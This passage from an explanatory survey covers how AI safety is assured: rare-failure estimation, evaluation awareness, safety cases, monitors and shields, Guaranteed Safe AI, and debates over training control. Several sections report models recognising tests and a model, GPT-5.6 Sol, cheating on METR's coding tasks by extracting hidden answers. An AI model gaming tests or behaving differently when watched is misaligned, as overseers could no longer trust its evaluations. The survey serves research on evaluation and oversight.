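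Running each prompt only once can also mislead. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*) gave five language models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most probable next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Most of the sampled answers may still have been refusals, but a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse every time when thousands of people send the same request.

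A trained model judged these answers, and its mistakes alone could produce a high figure. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. Such mistakes probably don't explain most of the 74.0%, because the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests when it judged another model, Olmo-3-7B.

Missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it never detects some type of failure, a clean test sets no limit on how often that type occurs.

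The statistical bounds require the same condition on inputs, and small changes can break it. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings, not designed as attacks, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Estimating rates too small to observe

Importance sampling can estimate a rare event's probability from far fewer trials than direct sampling. The tester samples from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model gives it with probability 0.1. In 1,000 samples, the altered model gives this answer about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability. With 1,000 samples from the original model, the tester would have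 about a 90% chance of never seeing the answer.

Angell and colleagues made their models less likely to refuse by adding a fixed vector to the internal activations. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Correcting for the change to the model gives the right estimate on average, but a single test can still be far off if the altered model rarely produces a type of failure that the original produces.

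Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, alters a model by reversing its safety training. In one example, they fine-tuned a model to compare passwords in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. They count an ordinary comparison as a failure because it can leak that information. Typically, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model fails in 2,000 runs, so direct testing at that scale can't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

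ALE compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each next token, then shifts them in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning. One step restores the original model, and further steps go beyond it. At 4.5 steps beyond the original, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. The token probabilities of those failures show how fast the failure rate changes with each step, so the method can extrapolate the rate back to the fine-tuned model, 5.5 steps away.

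The result depends heavily on the estimated rate of change. If the failure rate fell fivefold with each step, the fine-tuned model would fail about 17 times in a million. If the rate fell sixfold, the model would fail about 6 times in a million. Nothing proves that the rate falls by the same factor at every step, but 37 of the 41 ALE estimates were within a factor of three of independent direct measurements. The method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 judged answers. The method needs the full token probabilities of both models, which an outside tester of a closed model usually can't get.

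*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which leaves the model unchanged. The method uses the model's internal activity to identify partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and devotes more of the sampling to continuing them.

### Rare inputs

These methods estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random input makes a model produce a given output. They used transformers with one, two and four layers that always chose the most probable next token. For each of eight kinds of random text, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often the models produced each token. They then chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and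 one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs.

One approach searches for inputs that produce the token and uses importance sampling to correct for the search. The other doesn't need to find such an input. It records the model's internal state on many ordinary inputs, splits each state into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the token. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and the search approach did best.

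That ranking depends on how the methods are scored. Searching often found nothing for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error doesn't work for zeros, so they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which aren't known for a real system. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods on the same benchmark without this adjustment. They added a method that reaches a rare event in stages, much as a one-in-a-million event can be six successive one-in-ten events. Their method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombining internal states did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably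 prefer overestimates.

Searching for an input that produces a particular output can also fail because it would take too much computation. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from the model's input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hashes as random. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no feasible amount of testing will find.

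All of this work used very small models and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long texts or actions in the outside world.

### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied what a small test can show about a model's behaviour over a much larger number of uses. For each query, they measured the probability that the model responds with an unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They then examined how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

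Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be 1 in 100 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 10 among 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit a line of this kind to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

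The experiments tested the method on requests for instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of them measured the probability of one specific sentence, because that is quick to calculate. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

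These forecasts assume that future queries resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt. They can also miss a type of failure that never occurred in the test, a problem that *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) analyses mathematically. If one query in 10,000 triggers such a failure, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the line then describes only the ordinary queries. In 100,000 uses, there will be about ten such failures.

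### When a model recognises the test

Testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model fails in 1% of real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Running more trials will only bring the measured failure rate closer to 0.05%, one twentieth of the real rate.

Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

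Some of this may come from recognising a writing style. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models, and which model wrote a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may differ from a company's private traffic.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model can also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. In all six, the classifier could distinguish test prompts from those in real use, with an AUROC above 0.7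 at the best layer.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then changed its internal activity to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. This is a promising way to check for the problem, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers in this experiment already knew what difference to look for.

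*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an official assessment in which an outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

### One model, three measurements

METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, ran into a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

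METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
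|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. More trials could narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which scoring rule is right.

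Whether to count cheating on a test as a failure or a success depends on what the measurement is for. A customer who wants working software gains nothing when a model copies the expected answer, so scoring it as a failure makes sense. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions has reason to count an exploited bug as a success, because finding and exploiting bugs is itself an ability. Neither score shows whether the model could have solved the task without cheating.

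METR relied on other evidence, namely further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, for its overall judgement that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But a cleaner result from a future model would be hard to interpret, because training might have either removed the misconduct or taught the model to hide it. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't rule out hidden misconduct, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

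### Safety cases

No single test can establish whether a system is safe enough to use, so developers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did.

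For claim B, take the developer from the section on statistical bounds, whose model got at most 12 of 2,000 examination questions about medicines wrong. A safety case for offering this model to patients might have six steps:

1. The model got at most 12 of the 2,000 questions wrong, according to the test records.
2. If the questions were independent random draws from the pool and the marking was right, the error rate for the pool is at most 1%, with 95% confidence.
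3. The marking was right. A second expert has checked a sample of it.
4. Patients' questions resemble those in the pool. The developer has compared the pool with questions from a trial service.
5. The model answers patients as accurately as it answers tests.
6. An error rate of 1% is acceptable for this service.

Only step 2 is a proof. Steps 3 to 5 are empirical claims, and step 5 is difficult to check for the reasons given above. Step 6 is a judgement about harm and benefit that measuring the model cannot replace.

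A safety case for claim A could include a stronger proof, because a verifier covers every input in the stated region. The safety case would still need evidence that the sensors report the true distance and that the aircraft runs the network the verifier checked, with arithmetic close enough for the proof to apply.

Setting out the steps also shows where more testing would help. If steps 3, 4 and 5 each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 70%. Testing the model on another 100,000 examination questions would give a more precise error rate in step 2, but it wouldn't raise that 70%.

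## Guaranteeing the system around the model

A system can have a guarantee that its learned part lacks. For example, an agent that decides to delete an email needs the mail service to delete it. A short, ordinary program between the two can refuse the request, and its developers can prove that it will always refuse such requests, even if nobody can prove anything about the agent's language model.

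### A monitor that stops listed actions

Such a program is a monitor, which checks each action of a running system and can stop it. Amer and colleagues' theorem on exact guards covers finished outputs, and they prove another for monitors. They treat a run as a sequence of actions and a rule as a set of forbidden sequences. If a sequence is forbidden, so is every longer sequence that begins with it, because later good behaviour can't undo a violation. An exact monitor stops every run that would break the rule, just before it does so, and never stops any other run. Such a monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable.

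The proof follows the one for guards, except that someone with an exact monitor tests a sequence by feeding the monitor the actions one at a time and seeing whether it stops.

Many useful rules are decidable. The simplest list forbidden actions, while others depend on earlier actions, such as "send no mail after opening a confidential file". A monitor can enforce such a rule by stopping a script when it tries to send mail. It doesn't have to predict from the script's text whether the script will send mail, which no algorithm can do for every possible script. Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling an agent's actions where they leave the system over judging in advance the text that requests them.

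The monitor has to see every action and be able to stop it. A monitor that can only stop a run can enforce rules about what must never happen, but it can't make an agent finish its work.

For claim C, suppose a monitor enforces the list from the email example, which permits only searching the mailbox, reading messages and replying to the user. The agent then could not have archived or deleted anything, whatever its weights. A monitor cannot enforce "what the user meant" until someone specifies which sequences of actions that forbids. A developer could have a language model turn each request into a list of permitted actions. The monitor would enforce that list exactly, but nothing would guarantee that the list matched what the user meant.

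The monitor can't recognise every script that would secretly copy outgoing mail, so an agent that is allowed to write files could still write one. A second monitor on outgoing mail can stop the script when it runs, but only on computers that this monitor covers.

### Shields, certificates and backup controllers

Stopping an email agent usually leaves the mailbox as it is, but switching off a moving car's controller doesn't stop the car. Because a collision isn't an action that a monitor can block, the system has to intervene earlier.

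Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a wall, and full braking reduces the speed by 5 metres per second every second. At v metres per second, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop. If d is the distance to the wall, the car can still stop in time as long as this number is not negative:

h = d − v²/10

A shield is a program that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Here, the shield calculates what h would be after the controller's proposed action and brakes fully instead if the result is negative. When the car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, h is 10. Holding that speed for one second would leave the car 30 metres away with h at −10, so the shield brakes. After one second of full braking, the car is 32.5 metres away and moving at 15 metres per second, and h is still 10. Full braking never lowers h, so a car that starts with h at zero or above never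 hits the wall, however long it drives and whatever the controller proposes.

A shield that checked only for a collision in the next second would let the car hold its speed for two seconds, leaving it 10 metres from the wall when it needs 40 to stop.

The function h is a barrier certificate for the shielded car. It starts at zero or above, is negative in every unsafe state, and cannot fall below zero. Such a function is a control barrier function if some available action always keeps it from falling below zero. A shield can then choose the safe action closest to the one the controller proposed. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), a case study on drug dosing, describes how a computer can find this action by solving a small optimisation problem at each time step.

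Full braking is the backup controller in this example. In this arrangement, called a simplex architecture, a complex controller runs as long as the backup could still keep the system safe, and the backup takes over just before it no longer could. The safety proof has to cover the backup and the switch but not the complex controller, and the switch has to check only the next step or two.

The proof holds only if the brakes work as assumed. If a wet road cuts their force by a fifth, a car 40 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second starts with h at zero and still hits the wall at about 9 metres per second. The system also needs a safe backup. An email agent can stop and ask the user, but a system that gives urgent medical advice may do harm by not answering.

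To show that a system settles at a target, engineers use a Lyapunov function, which is positive everywhere except at the target and keeps falling until the system gets there. Suppose a drone is e metres from its intended height and a network chooses a correction u, so that the next error is e − u. If u is always between 0.5 and 1.5 times e, each step at least halves the size of the error, which serves as the Lyapunov function. A drone that starts 8 metres off is then within 0.125 metres after six steps. A verifier can check whether the network always keeps u in this range, and if it does, the drone will settle at its intended height.

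For complicated systems, researchers often train a second network as the certificate. A verifier still has to check the certificate's conditions on every state, because good results on sampled states don't guarantee that the conditions hold everywhere. Sirman and colleagues point out that making a certificate more flexible also makes it harder to verify.

### Neural controllers over several seconds

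Without a certificate, a verifier can follow the system forward in time. It starts with a box of possible states, bounds the network's outputs for all of them, and calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach by the next control step. It then repeats the process from that region. To be sure of including every reachable state, the region has to be slightly larger than necessary, and the excess compounds. If each step makes the region 5% wider than necessary, it is about 130 times as wide as necessary after 100 steps.

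*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of programs that do this. In 2026, four programs attempted 12 benchmarks, some with several cases. Each program reported results for its own selection of cases, so the rows below are not a ranking.

| Program | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
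| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

There are few unknowns, but the problems are small. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and each claim covers between 0.4 and 40 seconds. The results were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach was faster.

Two benchmark claims have been proved only for some of the specified starting states. In the cart-pole benchmark, a controller balances a pole by moving a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA proved the claim only after shrinking the box of starting states to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or about 3% of its volume. In the spacecraft docking benchmark, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. No program solved this benchmark, and JuliaReach could prove the claim only for half the range of starting speeds.

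Training for verification helps here too. The navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with standard training, which uses single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

The answer can also depend on whether the controller acts at intervals or continuously. Three programs proved that a neural network controller brings a pendulum into the required range when the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the same controller as acting continuously and found a violation.

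VerticalCAS, another benchmark, follows an aircraft collision-avoidance system for ten seconds, whereas claim A concerns a single piece of advice. The benchmark requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. The system meets this requirement for two of four starting rates of descent if the pilot always chooses the middle of the recommended accelerations, but only for the slowest descent if the pilot always chooses the worst one. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a violation is not yet a collision, but checking one piece of advice at a time would not reveal the violation.

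### From one dose to any number of doses

Sirman and colleagues avoided the growing error by finding a condition on a single decision that protects every later one. Their network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Every 12 hours it receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. They trained it on 50 simulated patients whose doses came from a fixed set of rules.

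The system property is that the concentration never goes above a limit, however many doses the patient receives. In their model of the body, each dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which its effect fades. The condition on the network is:

current concentration + highest rise from the new dose ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is 20 units and every 100 milligrams raises the concentration by at most 1 unit. At a concentration of 12, the network may give at most 800 milligrams. If the concentration is 14 at the next decision, it may give at most 600.

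The proof is by induction. At each decision, the concentration is at or below the limit. If the time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak, earlier doses have already peaked and their contribution can only fall. The new dose adds no more than the remaining margin, so the concentration stays within the limit until the next decision, when the same argument applies.

The verifier Marabou checks the condition on the network, which is possible because the highest rise is proportional to the dose. The proof assistant Rocq checks every step of a human-written proof that covers the body's equations and the induction. An earlier method, VerSAILLE, splits the problem similarly and has produced guarantees that hold for unlimited time in aircraft collision avoidance.

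As written, the theorem fully covers only patients who start with no drug in their blood. Its formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses that the controller gives, so any drug already in the blood affects the first dose but isn't counted afterwards. If the concentration of that earlier drug is already falling, adding it to the formula would cover these patients too, because the same induction still works.

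Sirman and colleagues state other limits. Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an unchecked assumption, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation between the programs could invalidate the result. The method also needs a condition on the network that is simple enough for a verifier to check, and not every system has one. They wanted only to show that a trained network can meet the condition, so they did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, and a network that never gave any antibiotic would also meet the condition.

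The guarantee also depends on constants for how fast the patient absorbs and clears the drug. Suppose the absorption constant is 1 per hour and failing kidneys halve the clearance constant from 0.1 to 0.05. In the model, a dose then raises the peak concentration by about 10% more, so the 800 milligrams above would take the concentration to 20.8 instead of 20.

A clamp could give the same guarantee without a network verifier. One line of code would reduce any dose that exceeds the remaining margin to that margin, and the induction would hold for every network. Verifying the network reveals more about what training produced, but the clamp is easier to trust.

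### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of argument to much more capable systems. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

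In the dosing system, the world model is the equations for the drug, the specification is the concentration limit, and the verifier is Marabou together with Rocq. Besides an absolute guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable with enough computation. They want public deliberation to set the acceptable level of risk, and the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification.

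Their case against relying on tests alone is partly historical. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Relying on tests also means assuming that the world stays the same. A self-driving car may complete a million safe miles, but as other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them.

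The bridge comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge engineers had a good theory of loads and materials. The main dispute about Guaranteed Safe AI is whether anyone can build an equally good model of the situations in which advanced AI will act.

### The objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs work for fully specified systems of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't provide. He also doubts that anyone could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions, even if the rules were complete. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological models some proposals require would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that scientists still don't know what much of human RNA does.

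Supporters of the approach reply that a world model can be sound without being exact. For example, it could give an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature instead of predicting the exact value. To prove that a virus can't infect people, they suggest checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which doesn't require simulating a whole body. They accept that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

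The reply answers the demand for exact predictions, but someone still has to show that the bounds are true and narrow enough to be useful. In the dosing example, a model could allow for a range of clearance rates and reduce the doses accordingly. Researchers know which few constants matter for dosing, but nobody has a comparable list for an AI system that advises a government.

A learned model of the world doesn't solve this by itself. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that current world models learn to predict what usually happens. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety argument needs to establish what happens to this car when visibility drops, and whether the assumptions behind the car's approval still hold.

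Predictions also become less reliable over longer periods. Supporters answer that a guarantee can cover a short period, after which the system must pass verification again or hand over to a backup. This works for the car because braking is safe from every state the shield allows. A short guarantee doesn't help with an action whose harm appears only years later.

A separate objection is that specifications are hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against actions that could plausibly harm a human would require formal definitions of harm and causation, which are hard to give. Another critic asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Supporters reply that specifications can be narrow, such as a list of states that a power grid must never enter. They consider the approach a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended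 for a formal definition of safety.

Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. Supporters answer that many narrow applications could together protect much of the infrastructure that a dangerous AI, or a person using one, might attack. That would be valuable, but it is a different aim from proving that a general AI system is safe.

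He also calls the proposal vaporware and asks for a demonstration. Supporters point to existing uses of formal methods in aviation and railways, and expect AI to make the modelling much faster. The dosing system is a working example of the three parts, but its network is tiny and it hasn't treated any patients.

### How ARIA's programme changed

*Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. It aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in settings such as energy grids, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

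By May 2026, ARIA had cancelled the machine learning part of the programme. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models went to verification tools instead. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its first area of application.

Ammann's two reasons are that AI had advanced faster than the original plan expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA explains that better tools for the next generation of AI now seemed a better investment than specialised models to use those tools. It had also started from the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it now considers that hypothesis false.

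The new plan focuses on proving properties of what AI systems produce, such as software, chip designs and control systems. Suppose a language model writes a program that sorts lists, together with a proof that the program is correct. A small, trusted checker can verify the proof without information about the model's weights or training. If the model's output contains a mistake or is deceptive, the checker rejects the proof and nobody has to use the program.

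There is good evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Ammann cites an American programme in which testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and the verified components survived. Writing the proofs needed to verify large systems used to take an enormous amount of human work, and ARIA is betting that AI agents can do most of it.

People still have to write or check the specification. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Ammann expects more and more of the trust in such systems to rest on specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme is about helping people examine them.

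A correct proof also covers only the finished program, not what the agent did while writing it. An agent could deliver a verified sorting program and delete someone's email along the way. Establishing Claim C would still require a monitor on the agent's actions.

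## Does a mathematical training objective give people control over what is learned?

A monitor can stop an agent from deleting email, but developers would rather train an agent that doesn't try. Some people argue that training gives developers control because it is a mathematical procedure, while others argue that it can't give them control because nobody understands the result. They disagree partly because they use "control" to mean three different things.

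### Control of the procedure, the loss and the behaviour

Developers control the training procedure almost completely. They choose the data, the loss, the network architecture and the optimiser. If they rerun the program with the same random seed, they get the same weights, apart from differences caused by rounding.

People also control the training loss fairly well. When it stops falling, they can change the step size, enlarge the model or train for longer, and this usually helps, even though the convergence theorems don't cover real training runs. Training can even fit randomly assigned image labels, which have no pattern to learn.

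Behaviour on new inputs is much harder to control, because those inputs don't enter the loss. As with the two weights trained on one example, many settings of the weights can have the same loss but produce different outputs on a new input. A developer who trains an assistant to refuse requests for weapon designs can test it on a thousand such requests. But to rule out unwanted side effects, the developer also has to know which other behaviours to check.

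### The case that training gives control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers can read and adjust every parameter of a model, and so can shape it more directly than evolution or upbringing shapes a mind. Parents can reward, punish and explain, but they can't see which connections in a child's brain produced a lie, or weaken them. Gradient training calculates, for each batch of examples, how every weight should change to lower the loss. Developers can also copy a model, try a change on the copy and discard it if the result is bad.

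Gradient descent can teach a model more from a thousand batches of training text than natural selection can store in genes over a thousand generations. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (If Anyone Builds It), the genetic instructions for building a human had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, and natural selection could add only a handful of bits per generation.

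Belrose and Pope also argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its user, gradient descent would make such plans less likely in future, because they depend on circuitry that training can change (quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*). A person, by contrast, can keep a secret wish for years without acting on it.

This argument is strong when the plan changes the model's outputs on the training data in a way that increases the loss, and weaker when the plan doesn't affect those outputs. Suppose a network contains the unit ReLU(x − 100), and x stays below 50 throughout fine-tuning. The unit always outputs 0, and small changes to its weights don't alter this, so their gradient is exactly zero. If pre-training built the unit for larger values of x, fine-tuning on the loss alone will leave it in place. But many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at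 each step, which would gradually shrink the unit's weights toward zero. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.9999, an unused weight falls to about 37% of its size after 10,000 steps.

### The case that engineers understand only the machinery

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers understand the process that produces a model but not the model itself. They suggest that experts often find this insulting because they take the claim that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI to mean that nobody understands training, which experts know a lot about.

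Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent can store far more than evolution can, but draw the opposite conclusion. In their account, our ancestors benefited from looking friendly, and genes for real friendliness were a compact way to make them look friendly. Natural selection couldn't fit a complete guide to lying into the genome, but gradient descent can store huge numbers of separate conversational patterns, which makes such a shortcut less necessary. A model could be honest in every training conversation because it is honest everywhere, or because it has learned many patterns that happen to be honest in those conversations. If both produce the same outputs in training, the loss doesn't distinguish them.

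This is a good reason not to assume that a model that is honest in training will be honest everywhere. It doesn't show which solution training will find, since gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions, as *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges.

*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* divides the problem of controlling AI into two parts. Developers first need a target that would be safe even if a very capable system pursued it. They then need a model that pursues that target rather than something that only correlated with it during training. Access to every weight helps with the second part, but the first requires specifying the right target.

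Other critics concede more to Belrose and Pope. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* sees access to the weights as a reason for hope, but points out that having the weights is very different from understanding them, and that research into their meaning is slow. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* argues that competition and poor coordination could lead to an AI takeover even if making AI controllable were technically easy. This claim is about whether people will use a method of control, so it could be true even if Belrose and Pope are right about training.

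A third view is that control is partial and that developers have to establish it by experiment, one behaviour at a time. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D’Amour and Heller, 2021) recommends a similar approach, in which developers write down what they require of a model besides accuracy, stress-test it, and repeat the process as the requirements and the world change. The strongest argument for this view is that a developer who measures a behaviour can often improve it without knowing how the weights produce it. The main difficulty is with behaviours that nobody thought to measure.

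### The claim that the problem was "resolved"

In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem that nobody can see the logic behind a model's conclusions. It later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* describes the responses. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on how models work internally, said almost anyone in machine learning should have known the statement was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, later acknowledged it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it.

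The site has a stake in this dispute, but it also cites outside sources for its conclusion. It quotes Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who said in 2024 that people don't understand how neural networks work, and it reports similar admissions by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Researchers do understand some mechanisms well enough to use them. In one demonstration from 2024, a model with 8 billion parameters answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each part of the model. Some of the parts most active during this answer responded to the September 11 attacks, and others to dates or Bible verses, in which 9.11 comes after 9.9. When they suppressed the parts for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that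 such an error would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

The claim that opacity is "resolved" is therefore wrong, but Belrose and Pope don't need it. Gradient descent changes the weights that affect the loss whether or not anyone knows what those weights mean. Their view depends on how these changes affect behaviour outside the training data.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently elsewhere

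*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may still differ in ways that matter to users.

D'Amour and Heller, who took part in that work, describe its main experiment. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same layout, data and settings, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost equally well on ordinary test photographs. The researchers then tested them on an existing collection of photographs altered by, for example, blurring or a change in contrast. On some of these tests, accuracy varied between models by orders of magnitude more than on the ordinary photographs. Larger models pre-trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern when only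 the fine-tuning seed changed.

The same thing happened in medical applications. For models that detect eye disease, the choice of seed affected accuracy much more on images from a new type of camera than on ordinary test images. For models that recognise skin conditions, it affected accuracy for different skin types even though overall accuracy was stable. The seed also affected how much language models relied on links between gender and occupation.

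In these experiments, controlling the loss did not give developers full control of behaviour. They got the accuracy they trained for each time, but the arbitrary choice of random seed determined part of how the models behaved otherwise. A developer who cares about blurred photographs could gain some control by testing all 50 models on them and keeping the best one, or by adding blurred photographs to the training data. This works only for requirements that someone has thought of. The experiments are also too old to show how much the seed matters in current language models.

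### Narrow training with broad effects

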